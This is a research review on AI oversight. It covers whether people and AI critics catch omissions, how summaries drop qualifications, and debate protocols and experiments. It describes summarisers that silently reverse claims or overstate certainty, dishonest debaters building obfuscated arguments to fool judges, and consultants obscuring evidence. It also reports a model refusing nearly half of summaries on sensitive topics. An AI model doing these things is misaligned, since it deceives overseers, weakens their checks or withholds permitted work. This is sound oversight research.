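### Do people notice a missing step?

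Giving people texts with something missing can test the first assumption. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) did this with AI-written explanations in *Critical or Compliant?*. Each of the 800 participants saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, an AI's step-by-step reasoning about it, and its verdict that the behaviour was morally acceptable or unacceptable. The researchers left some explanations clean and altered others by removing a critical step, inserting a contradiction or adding an invented fact. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7. The d' column is calculated from the published rates, counting errors reported in clean explanations as false alarms.

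| Explanation | Flagged as faulty | d' | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | – | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 0.75 | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented fact | 66.3% | 1.44 | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People were half as sensitive to a missing step as to the other two errors. They still noticed some gaps, so the model's first assumption is too pessimistic for this task. But they could compare the reasoning with the picture and the description, while someone who reads a summary without its source has less to check it against. The missing step was also the error itself in this task, whereas a gap in a summary hides an error elsewhere.

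Park and colleagues point out that some participants may have noticed the missing step but excused it because they thought it too obvious to mention. This is more likely with moral questions than with calculations, because readers can easily supply a premise they already hold.

When participants missed an error, they agreed with the verdict and trusted the system about as much as people who had read an explanation without errors. Those who found an error gave much lower ratings. For missing steps, 27.5% of participants overlooked the error and rated their agreement or trust at least 5, about twice the share for contradictions (14.5%) or invented facts (13.0%). The direction of the effect is uncertain because the researchers did not assign people to notice or miss errors, and someone who already disagrees with a verdict may look harder for a fault.

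Participants also reported fewer errors when the explanation sounded confident: 40.5% reported one when it used phrases such as "without doubt", compared with 50.4% when it was full of "might" and "perhaps". Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses error detection. However, these percentages seem to include the clean explanations, since the average across tones is 46%, close to the 48% for all four kinds of explanation and far from the 58% for the three faulty kinds. If so, the drop could come from a higher criterion as easily as from a lower d'. A summariser that removes hedges along with facts may make the reader less suspicious as well as less informed.

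### AI checkers have the same blind spot

An AI critic that has read the source could tell the reviewer what a summary leaves out, as the critics in the previous section did with faults in summaries, but only if it notices the omission. Park and colleagues gave six AI models the same explanations, and the models recognised 30% to 68% of the missing steps, compared with 70% to 94% of the contradictions. When the researchers repeated the test five times on a smaller set, the checker found every contradiction in all five runs but only 42% of the omissions in any run.

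The checker's results depended heavily on its instructions. When asked a general question about errors, it found 31% of the omissions and wrongly flagged 20% of the clean explanations. When given a list of the kinds of error to look for, it found 79% of the omissions with the same false alarm rate. This raised d', a measure of how well it distinguished flawed explanations from clean ones, from about 0.3 to 1.6. With a prompt specifically about omissions, it found 90% but also flagged half the clean explanations, so d' was only 1.3. Compared with the list, this prompt mostly made the checker more likely to flag any explanation, flawed or not.

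*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tests AI reviewers on longer documents. The benchmark has 100 errors, ten in each of ten psychology papers, drawn from a list of 62 kinds of error. The errors in the first version were too basic and AI models found them easily, so Litvak made the test harder, partly by deleting text. In one paper, Litvak deleted the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

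The best system, GPT-5.5 with a high reasoning setting, caught 71 errors, and the worst, a commercial review tool, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93 errors and missed seven, all of them deletions. In one, Litvak had removed the statements about preregistration and about reporting all measures and exclusions. A careful reviewer would ask about these missing statements, because without them a reader cannot rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published the one that worked.

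Seven is a small number, and Litvak does not report how many of the 100 errors were deletions, so the result does not give a detection rate for deletions. An AI model also decided which comments matched which errors, and only some of its decisions were checked by hand. More seriously, the false alarm rate is unknown, because nobody assessed how many of the comments were right. The systems in the published ranking made about 3,600 comments on the ten papers, though many of the comments presumably overlap. A person who had to read about 360 comments per paper to benefit from the pooled result would be short of time again.

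Still, pooling worked much better for inserted mistakes than for the hardest deletions. Similarly, majority votes on fake videos made up for distraction better than for compression. In *AbsenceBench*, which Litvak cites, AI models did badly at identifying deleted passages even with both the original and the edited document.

### How many qualifications survive

The value of q depends on the summariser and on the kind of detail. The best-known evidence concerns the limits that scientists put on their conclusions. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten AI models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles from leading journals. They called a conclusion broad if it did at least one of three things:

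- It described a whole category without saying how many ("parental warmth is protective").
- It reported a result in the present tense, as if it held beyond the people in the study.
- It recommended an action.

According to one abstract, a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but did not affect body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary described dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients, leaving out the dose, the placebo, the 26 weeks and the lack of effect on body mass index. The sentence reads well, and nothing in it would prompt a doctor to look for the missing details.

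Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a broad conclusion. The other 80 had limited conclusions, and the share of these that stayed limited in the summary is a direct estimate of q for this kind of detail. The figures below are calculated from the published counts.

| Summariser | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83% | 90% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% | not tested |
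| ChatGPT-4.5 | 68% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 64% | 16% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 40% | 24% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 11% | 9% |

Peters and Chin-Yee also report these results as the increase in broad conclusions over all 100 abstracts. For DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3, the increase ranged from 26% to 73% across the prompts. Claude's summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. For unknown reasons, telling a model not to introduce inaccuracies backfired for every model given that instruction except Claude. Across all models, the instruction roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion.

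For the full articles, the team also had summaries that physicians had written for a medical digest. The conclusions in these summaries were not significantly broader than those in the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries as in the physicians' summaries.

The test counts even a change of tense, from "was associated" to "is associated", as a broader claim, though many readers would not be misled by it. Peters and Chin-Yee also did not judge whether other evidence justified a broader conclusion. The percentages therefore overstate how often a summary would lead someone to a wrong decision, but they fairly measure how often a summary drops a stated limit.

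These models are old by late 2026 standards, and nobody appears to have rerun the test on their successors. The closest newer work, *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), measured whether AI models change how certain a claim sounds. Five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, paraphrased, simplified or summarised 500 academic abstracts. They made 11% to 23% of the claims sound more certain, which was 3 to 11 times as often as they made claims sound less certain. An AI judge made these comparisons. People's ratings supported its judgements on single sentences, but the researchers had not yet checked its judgements on whole documents against people's ratings.

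Larger models did not solve the problem. When asked to rewrite scientific findings as newspaper copy, Claude Opus 4.7 made 32% of them sound more certain, compared with 50% for the small Claude model. The full-size GPT-5.4 did so for 15%, no better than its mid-sized version. Explicitly telling the models to preserve certainty worked better than asking for accuracy had in the earlier test. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, but the models still changed the certainty of around 40% of the sentences.

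*Gavel* (2026) gives a rough figure for how often summaries of legal cases omit whole facts. It compared twelve AI models' summaries of long court cases with a checklist of what a summary should contain. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66.6 for precision, which measures whether the included items are right, and 55.3 for recall, which measures how many of the relevant items are included. If a flaw were as likely to be mentioned in a summary as an average checklist item, q would be a little over one half. Part of the loss is due to length, since most of the commercial models wrote 500 to 800 words where people wrote about 1,200.

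### Summaries that add or repair

Unsupported claims can be a bigger problem than omissions. *Faithful by Design* (2026) compared AI summaries of clinical trials, and of the six qualities that annotators rated, unsupported claims received the worst score. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all regularly included statements with no basis in the trial record. A reviewer is more likely to catch such a statement than an omission, because it appears in the summary and can be checked. But if reviewers blame the underlying work for unsupported claims that the summariser added, F rises, contrary to the third assumption of the model.

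Unnecessary warnings can raise F too. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, asked twelve AI models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review. GPT-6 Astra explicitly withdrew 7.9% of the original claims, while no other model withdrew more than 1%. Astra also added many qualifications that had no basis in the paragraph. Two doctoral students checked its changes against the full papers and found that most of the withdrawn claims had been overstated, but most of the added qualifications were redundant.

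None of this happened when the model was asked only to polish the text. A few words in the prompt can therefore determine whether the same model keeps the level of caution unchanged or adds much more. These were revisions, and summaries may differ. If a summariser did attach caveats to everything, reviewers could no longer use them to decide which outputs to look at.

A summariser can also hide a flaw by correcting it in the summary. Suppose an AI writes a health leaflet with a false claim about a vaccine, and a second AI summarises the leaflet for the person who has to approve it. If the summary gives the correct fact instead, the reviewer approves a leaflet that is still wrong. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) show in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* that this kind of correction is common. They wrote 940 pairs of short documents that were identical except for the main claim. In one version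 the claim agreed with what AI models generally treat as true, and in the other it contradicted it. Every model they tested summarised the contradicting version less faithfully, by 4 to 32 percentage points.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the biggest gap, but the kind of failure matters more to a reviewer than the rate. On documents about health misinformation, social bias and similar topics, Claude refused to write 47% of the summaries and silently reversed the claim in only 1%. The open model Tulu-3 70B reversed the claim in 47%, up from 6% before it was trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A refusal is inconvenient, but it leads the reviewer to the original document, which a reversed claim gives them no reason to open. In the omission model, these reversals lower q most for the false claims that an AI recognises, which are the ones it could best report.

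### Oversight through layers of summaries

When a record is too long for a reviewer to check a summary against it, one option is to check the summary in stages. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues built such a system at OpenAI as an experiment in scalable oversight, described in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). Their models, based on GPT-3, summarized whole books, and most of the people who trained them never read the books.

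A program cuts the book into roughly 200 passages of about 600 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), and the AI summarises every passage. The program then joins the summaries of 10 to 13 neighbouring passages at a time, and the AI summarises each group, producing about 20 second-level summaries. The process repeats with up to eight summaries at a time until one remains, usually after four rounds. Each round shortens the text about five- to tenfold, though the last rounds often shorten it less.

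People supervised the AI by writing example summaries and choosing the better of two attempts at the same input. They judged each summary only against the text the AI had directly summarised, which was a passage of the book at the first level and a set of summaries from the level below at every higher level. Reading an entire book took a labeller more than 12 hours and summarising it took another hour, over 50 times as long as one of the small tasks.

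Two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the AI's summaries on a scale of 1 to 7. The best model received a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for more than 15%, but on average its summaries were much worse than the ones people wrote. Its full-book summaries also scored lower than its work at any individual level, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors that accumulate from one level to the next. Someone who knew only the ratings for the separate tasks would have overestimated the quality of the full-book summaries.

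Each layer of summary can look good even when the final summary leaves out many details. If a detail has a 90% chance of surviving each layer, it has a chance of 0.9³, or about 0.73, of surviving three layers, and 0.66 of surviving the four rounds of a typical book. With q at 0.66, the reviewer from the start of this section would have a hit rate of 0.61 instead of 0.84. The labeller who checks the top layer would still see only the last loss of 10%, because the details lost earlier are already missing from the text on the screen.

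A constant 90% is a simplification, because details that survive one round are often the prominent ones and may be safer in the next. Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase their own output five times. For scientific findings, almost all the change in certainty came in the first round. In radiology reports it kept building up, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the sentences sound more certain after one round and 40% after five. If each round had independently affected a fifth of the remaining sentences, the figure would have been 67%. So losses may compound more slowly than the simple product implies, although this evidence comes from paraphrases, which don't have to shorten the text as summaries do.

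For other details, 90% is far too high. Wu and colleagues describe a novel in which small signs of love or resentment build up over many chapters. Each sign is too minor for a chapter summary, so the AI can summarize every passage reasonably well and still leave out a main theme of the book. Detective stories pose a similar problem, because an early detail may become important only at the end. One AI summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* left out his presidency.

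A flaw in a long piece of AI work can be a pattern of small lapses. A summary of one hour's work may reasonably leave out a single skipped file, which may be unimportant by itself. But if the agent skipped a file every hour for the same reason, the pattern matters, and a reviewer who reads only the hourly summaries can't see it.

Layers of summary also hide distortions. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand, and the AI reported a marriage proposal. The rest of the chapter shows that the request was for a dance. A labeller who saw only that passage could not have known this either.

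Current AI models can read a whole book at once, so they no longer need the layers of summaries, although in *Gavel* most of the models that could take in a million tokens still did worse on the longest cases. People read no faster than they did in 2021, so a reviewer with only an hour may need the layers even when the AI does not.

With a tree of summaries, a reviewer who sees a surprising fact in the top summary can trace it down through the levels to the original passage and check whether it is right. This works for distorted and invented details, but an omitted detail leaves nothing in the top summary to trace, so the reviewer would have to start at the bottom, with the 200 passages.

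Wu and colleagues considered letting labellers consult the book when the summaries were contradictory or confusing. They decided against this because their models could take in little text at once and because it would have complicated the labellers' task. The rule would probably have caught some distortions, but it would have done little about omissions, since a summary with something missing is often clear and gives labellers no reason to check the book.

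## Debates before a judge who cannot see the evidence

In a debate, two AIs compete to persuade a judge who has seen little or none of the record. This gives the second AI, which has seen the full record, a reason to point out what the first one omits. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to train AI systems and first tested it on a task without words.

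### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

The task was to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small images. The judge was a neural network that saw only a few pixels of each image. Irving and colleagues trained it on pixels picked at random from the strokes of each digit and then left it unchanged. The game had four rules:

1. Two agents see the whole image. One argues for the right digit and the other for a wrong one.
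2. Both name their digits before play begins.
3. They take turns revealing one stroke pixel each, until the judge has four or six.
4. The judge picks whichever of the two digits fits the pixels better.

An agent can choose which pixel to reveal but cannot lie about it. The debate columns in the table give the share of images on which the honest agent won.

| Pixels shown | Random pixels | Debate | Debate in which the liar names no digit |
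|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

The debate results can be compared fairly with the random-pixel results, even though the judge picks from two digits in a debate and from ten with random pixels. The researchers played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits and counted the image as a loss if the judge accepted any of them, so the correct digit had to beat every alternative in both cases.

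Random pixels are a poor sample because many of them lie on strokes that several digits share. OpenAI's shorter account of the work, *AI safety via debate* (2018), gives an example in which the image is a 5 and the liar argues for a 6. The liar reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which fits both digits. The honest agent answers with pixels at the top right, where most 6s have no stroke. Each honest pixel helps the judge choose between 5 and 6, and an image usually contains more convincing pixels for the truth than for a lie. Debate works much less well if the liar does not name a digit in advance, because the liar can then switch to whichever wrong digit fits the pixels revealed so far.

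Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The best way to show that a digit is not an 8 is to reveal an empty spot where an 8 would have a stroke, but the rules allowed debaters to reveal only stroke pixels. As with omissions from a summary, the judge had trouble when the evidence was the absence of something.

### When only one side chooses the evidence

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI chooses all the evidence and argues for one answer, which may be wrong. *AI safety via debate* did not test consultancy, but a later experiment, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, did, using a similar game in which the judge sees 4 of the 36 squares of an image.

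When the judge saw only four random squares of each image, it recognised 60.6% of MNIST digits. A helper instead chose the squares that made the judge most confident in the answer of a network that saw the whole image. With those squares, the judge was right 99.2% of the time, as often as that network. Four squares can therefore be enough if someone chooses them well and honestly.

The consultant instead named whichever digit it could make most convincing. The harder it searched for convincing squares, the less often that digit was right. Across six sets of images, its accuracy was 3 to 23 percentage points lower with a complete search than with no search. Debate's accuracy held up much better, and with a complete search it was 5 to 23 points higher than consultancy's on all six sets.

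Two further results make debate look less impressive. Debate was never more than 3 points better than averaging the judge's verdicts over all 58,905 possible choices of four squares. The opponent seems mainly to have kept the first agent from choosing the odd combinations of squares that fool the judge. Debate also lost its advantage when the researchers trained the judge on the squares the agents chose. Given the claimed digit, the trained judge was right 94.4% of the time under consultancy and at most 94.1% under debate.

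A judge who has learned how a consultant selects evidence can take that into account, but people who review AI work rarely get that much practice with known answers. Digits are also an easy case because even random squares give some information about the answer, whereas a reader can rarely answer a question about a book's plot from a few random lines.

### How a weak judge can check a long argument

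OpenAI also describes a game for people in which two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge does not. The debaters can say anything, true or false, but each can show the judge only one pixel. If one debater falsely says that a certain spot is green, the other can reveal that pixel and win. A debater who does not challenge the statement in effect concedes it. A single pixel can therefore keep the debaters honest through a long conversation. In OpenAI's informal games, the honest player tended to win.

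Irving and colleagues make this idea precise using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they need. They replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. NP is the class of problems for which such a program can check a "yes" answer if someone supplies a proof. For example, a completed sudoku is easy to check even if it was hard to solve. With a single adviser, the judge can settle only problems in NP, because it has to check the whole proof.

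An opponent changes the condition for winning. The first AI now needs a proposal x that survives every possible objection y:

∃x ∀y: the judge accepts (x, y)

Each extra round adds another "there exists" or "for every". If the number of rounds can grow with the question, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger.

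Counting primes shows how a judge can check a claim without testing every number. Suppose an AI says that there are 82,026 primes up to 2^20 (1,048,576), one more than there really are. The judge asks how many are in each half of the range. The two counts have to add up to 82,026, so at least one is wrong, and the opponent picks a half with a wrong count. The judge then splits that half in the same way. After 20 splits, the AI is making a false claim about a single number, and the judge tests whether that number is prime. The judge has done 20 additions and one test instead of more than a million tests.

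The PCP ("probabilistically checkable proof") theorem, proved in the early 1990s, shows that anyone with a proof for an NP problem can rewrite it so that a checker needs to read only a constant number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. The checker always accepts a correct proof and rejects any supposed proof of a false statement with at least some fixed probability. If that probability is one half, ten independent checks will miss a false proof about once in a thousand times.

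Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) proved in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* that a judge who reads a constant number of bits of a suitably written debate can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. Drucker later improved their construction in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, study a judge who makes no random choices, and also count the bits of the question that the judge reads. One debater writes down the result of every step of a calculation, and the other gives the position of one wrong step. For a calculation with a million elementary steps, the judge reads 23 bits, 20 to learn the position and three to check the step. Doubling the length of the calculation adds one bit.

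### What the theorems assume

These results depend on rewriting the proof in the PCP encoding, which makes any supposed proof of a false statement fail at a large share of the places where the checker might look. An ordinary proof may have one wrong line among thousands, which a random check would almost always miss. Reports and agent logs have no such encoding, so a manager could not check an AI's report by reading three random letters.

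The rewriting also requires a program that defines exactly what counts as a correct step. Nobody has a program that decides whether a contract is fair or a study is well designed, so we have to ask people. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) treats human judgement as a black box that answers questions without revealing how. The paper points out that two theorems are false for computations that consult a black box: the PCP theorem, and the theorem that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time checker of anything in PSPACE. Competition between two debaters still allows efficient checking in that setting.

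The theorems also assume that the judge makes no mistake on the one step they check. Irving and colleagues worry that people may reject a true step because it conflicts with what they already believe. They also describe a dispute reduced to whether one statement about "free functors" follows from three others. A judge who doesn't know the mathematics might still follow the logic, but debaters will not always be able to reduce a dispute that far. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) therefore bases its guarantees on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. Both error rates have to be supplied for each use.

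Finally, the evidence has to be genuine. Two AIs cannot usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody ever shows the judge the coin.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

In the prime-counting example, the opponent always knows which half contains the false number. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, found that real opponents often don't know where the error is. In its debates about physics questions, with human debaters and judges, dishonest debaters learned to build long arguments containing a fatal error that even an opponent who knew the conclusion was false could not find. Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments.

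Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is known not to be prime but that nobody has publicly factored. A dishonest debater argues that it has no prime factors other than itself by claiming that there are none below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but could not reliably say which without being able to factor the number.

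Barnes and Christiano do not think this trick would fool a judge, but they found less obvious versions for every physics question they studied. The dishonest debater picks a claim that sounds like one an honest debater would make and has about an even chance of being true even if the final answer is wrong. The debater builds on that claim and repeats the process until the argument is too large to search.

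Suppose such an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them false, and the judge has time to check 20 at random. The judge has a 2% chance of finding the false step. In the other 98% of cases, the judge sees 20 sound steps, just as in an honest argument of the same length. One debater says that an error is unlikely and the other says that there must be one, but either of them could be the honest one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) avoid the problem by making one debater write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. The other debater picks out a step that looks wrong. Human raters judge only that step, so the number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument. The honest debater needs little more computing power than the task requires, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power.

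Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The first AI leaves out a study and estimates a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If the second AI objects, the question goes to raters, and the first AI wins if close to 75% of them see the flaw. The final conclusion must not depend too heavily on small changes in such percentages. The number of judgements is constant but large. Even when the conclusion is not very sensitive to these changes (K = 1 in the paper's notation), the published protocol requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. The researchers chose the constants to make the proof work, so a practical version might need far fewer judgements.

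Writing everything out may also be impossible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI's own reasoning can be short while the version a person could check is too long to produce. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) therefore returns to splitting up claims but changes the opponent's task. The opponent only estimates how likely each part of the argument is to be true, instead of having to find the flaw, and the first AI has to show that one of the estimates is too high or too low. If neither can find a flaw, the opponent wins. In the RSA example, the opponent could give both claims about even odds, and the liar could not show that either estimate was wrong.

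This protocol also rejects some correct arguments. If a conclusion needs 1,000 independent steps to be true, it has a 37% chance of being true when the opponent gives each step a 99.9% chance, and a 90% chance when the opponent gives each step 99.99%. No debater could settle such a small difference in the estimates, so the protocol rejects arguments that depend on it. It accepts more false alarms, in which a correct argument is rejected, to avoid missing flaws. An early version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined sensitivity to such small differences, and a revision dated July 2026 corrects it.

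### Judges who have not read the story

Experiments with people have mostly used long stories, because researchers can give debaters an advantage in knowledge by not showing the judge the story. Irving and colleagues had suggested using a debater who knows more than the judge as a substitute for one who thinks better.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave 194 online workers multiple-choice questions about stories of about 5,000 words, mostly science fiction. The workers could open the story for only 90 seconds, enough to read about 7% of it at an average speed. Some saw only the story, some also saw short quotations that paid writers had chosen to support each of two answers, and some saw the writers' arguments as well. Workers did worst with the story alone and best with the quotations but no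 arguments. Clicking on a quotation took them to its place in the story, so the quotations worked like the pointers described in an earlier section.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of rebuttals because the two sides' arguments in the first experiment had not answered each other. The 16 judges, who had done well in a pilot, had up to five minutes per question and could abstain. When they gave an answer, they were right 81% of the time if they saw only quotations and 78% if they also saw arguments, both before and after the rebuttals. The difference was not statistically significant. When the penalty for wrong answers was higher, the judges abstained on 20% to 26% of the questions, and the arguments made no difference to their accuracy on the rest.

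In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judges, who saw only what the debaters wrote and quoted. The debaters included members of New York University's debate team. In consultancy, a single expert argued for the right answer half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. They were also better at knowing how sure to be after a debate, according to Julian Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*.

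Khan and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters on the same kind of task, with both people and weaker AI models as judges. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety via Debate* reports that the people reached 88% accuracy with debate, compared with a baseline of 60%. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used only AI judges but tested them on many kinds of task. Debate worked better than consultancy overall. It also worked better than giving the judge no help on tasks where the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, but the results of that comparison were mixed on other tasks.

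| Experiment | What the judge saw of the story | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One round of arguments, 2022 | All of it, for 90 seconds | Best with quotations and no arguments |
| Two rounds of arguments, 2022 | All of it, for up to 5 minutes | 81% with quotations, 78% with arguments added |
| Human and AI debaters, 2023 | Only what debaters quoted | 84% in debate, 74% in consultancy |
| AI debaters, human judges, 2024 | Only what debaters quoted | 88% in debate, 60% at baseline |

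The results conflict less than they seem to, because the comparison groups had different information. In the 2022 experiments, the comparison group already had the quotations, so those experiments measured only what the arguments added. Khan's baseline had neither quotations nor arguments, so much of the 28-point gain could have come from the quotations.

### Why two arguments are easier to judge than one

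A judge in consultancy must decide whether to accept a claim, so the verdict depends on the judge's criterion as well as on d'. A persuasive consultant can make a judge more willing to accept any claim, true or false. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which judges agreed with AI consultants more often as the consultants got stronger, and so became less accurate. Michael and colleagues likewise found that more skilled debaters lowered accuracy in consultancy, although they raised it in debate.

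A general tendency to believe what an AI says favours neither side in a debate, and the judge can compare two arguments. Signal detection theory predicts how much this comparison improves accuracy. If each argument gives the judge independent evidence of the same quality, accuracy in choosing between a right and a wrong one equals the AUC. Consultancy judges with 74% accuracy and no bias have a d' of about 1.3, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.82. Michael's judges reached 84% in debate, so most of their gain over consultancy could come from comparing two arguments, even if the debaters had never exposed each other's errors. This estimate is rough because the two arguments are about the same story and are not really independent.

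### What a verified quotation proves

In the hidden-story experiments, a judge could tell which quotations came from the story. In Khan's, for example, a program compared each quotation with the text and marked whether it matched. Like the pixels, verified quotations are evidence that a debater can choose but cannot make up. Without them, a dishonest debater could invent a passage, and the judge would have only the opponent's word that it was false.

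A match proves that the words are in the story but not that they mean what the debater says. One of Parrish's questions is about the main concern of an alien ship. The right answer is that the ship wants to deliver its passengers to its masters unharmed, and the wrong answer adds that the masters are bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the same line, in which the ship says that its masters will be displeased if a passenger arrives damaged.

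The writer for the right answer also pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. No quotation can prove that, but an opponent who has read the whole story and wants to win would quote such a mention if there were one, so the lack of a quotation supports the claim. A consultant who argues for the wrong answer has no opponent to point out what the story never mentions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that in the consultancies with human experts, judges made many of their mistakes because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

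Even an accurate quotation can mislead if a debater frames it well. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a judge can reach the right verdict on the debated question but be left with a distorted view of something else because of which true evidence the debaters selected. Checking quotations does not prevent this, and the opponent may have no reason to object to a distortion that does not affect who wins.

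### Debate experiments of 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have moved from stories to questions on which judges already have beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 and climate change and had them judge factual claims after a debate or a consultancy. Debate improved accuracy by 4% to 10% over consultancy, according to a summary by Longterm Wiki. The gain was modest, but it came on subjects where Irving and colleagues had feared people would believe whatever they wanted.

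*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries that take expertise to judge. The researchers chose material that the judges did not already know. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debates and 57.6% after. Those who began with low confidence improved the most, and those who were highly confident at the end were more often right. Weaker AI models did not improve when they judged the debates, so an experiment with AI judges may be a poor guide to how people would do.

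The percentages match 38 and 53 correct answers out of 92, which is a small sample, and with only ten topics, a few unusual ones could have affected the result. The researchers also say the benefit carried over to related subtopics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value for that rise was 1.0, so the data don't support a real effect.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested two simpler protocols for helping people judge AI answers and found no overall advantage for either. In the main experiment, people who did their own research online became more confident in an AI's answers, including the wrong ones, perhaps because they looked for evidence that the AI was right. Recchia and colleagues stress that their results provide little evidence about more elaborate methods such as full debates. They recommend checking whether any protocol beats simply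 trusting the AI, a comparison that matters more as AI systems become more accurate.

A debate may not need many rounds. *When does debate help a weak judge?* tested AI judges on code and logic problems and found that most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Removing the rebuttals hardly changed the verdicts. If the same holds for people, a reviewer could get most of the value of a debate from a proposed answer and one good objection, with much less to read. This would be similar to using a single AI critic, as described earlier.

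### The size and kind of the gap

A simple model explains why debate helps so much more in some experiments than in others. Suppose a question has two possible answers and one decisive passage. A judge who sees the passage answers correctly, and one who does not has to guess. Let s be the chance that the judge finds the passage alone, and h the chance that the honest debater gets it across to a judge who has not found it. Debate then raises accuracy by

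(1 − s) × h / 2

If the judge cannot see the story at all, s is 0, and a debater with h at 0.7 raises accuracy from 50% to 85%. If the judge finds the passage 60% of the time without help, the same debater raises accuracy only from 80% to 94%. If the judge and the debaters have the same evidence and ability, h may be close to 0, so the debate may take up time without improving accuracy. A debater can also talk a judge out of a correct answer. The model leaves out this risk, which is greatest when the judge would usually have been right alone.

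This fits the mixed results that Kenton and colleagues found on tasks without hidden text. It also supports a recommendation in *When does debate help a weak judge?* to check first that the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A critic that is no better adds little evidence, and the judge may still defer to it.

A larger gap between debaters and judge gives the debaters more to contribute but also makes them harder to check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites experiments by Engels and colleagues, who compared oversight methods in four games, including debate and a search for hidden backdoors in code. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in skill, but every method's success rate fell as the AI under oversight became stronger.

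It also matters whether the judge lacks the evidence or the expertise to understand it. A judge who has not read a story can understand a quotation from it at once, so one sentence can supply what was missing, but a judge who lacks expertise may see the decisive step of a proof or a chemical synthesis and still be unable to tell whether it is right. The hidden-story experiments are therefore good evidence about a manager who lacks the time to open an agent's log but could understand the line about the skipped invoices, and weaker evidence about a manager who would not understand the log. On the scientific questions of 2026, which came closer to the second case, people who had heard both sides were still wrong more than 40% of the time.

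## Reviewers with a few minutes, and AI trained on their approval

A reviewer's verdict can release or block a piece of work. Developers also use people's verdicts to train AI, making the kinds of output that people approved more likely. The flaws in later outputs then depend on what the reviewers could see. Training removes the flaws that reviewers notice, because those make approval less likely, but it doesn't discourage flaws that reviewers can't see, and it encourages them if they make the work look better.

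### Thirty rounds of training

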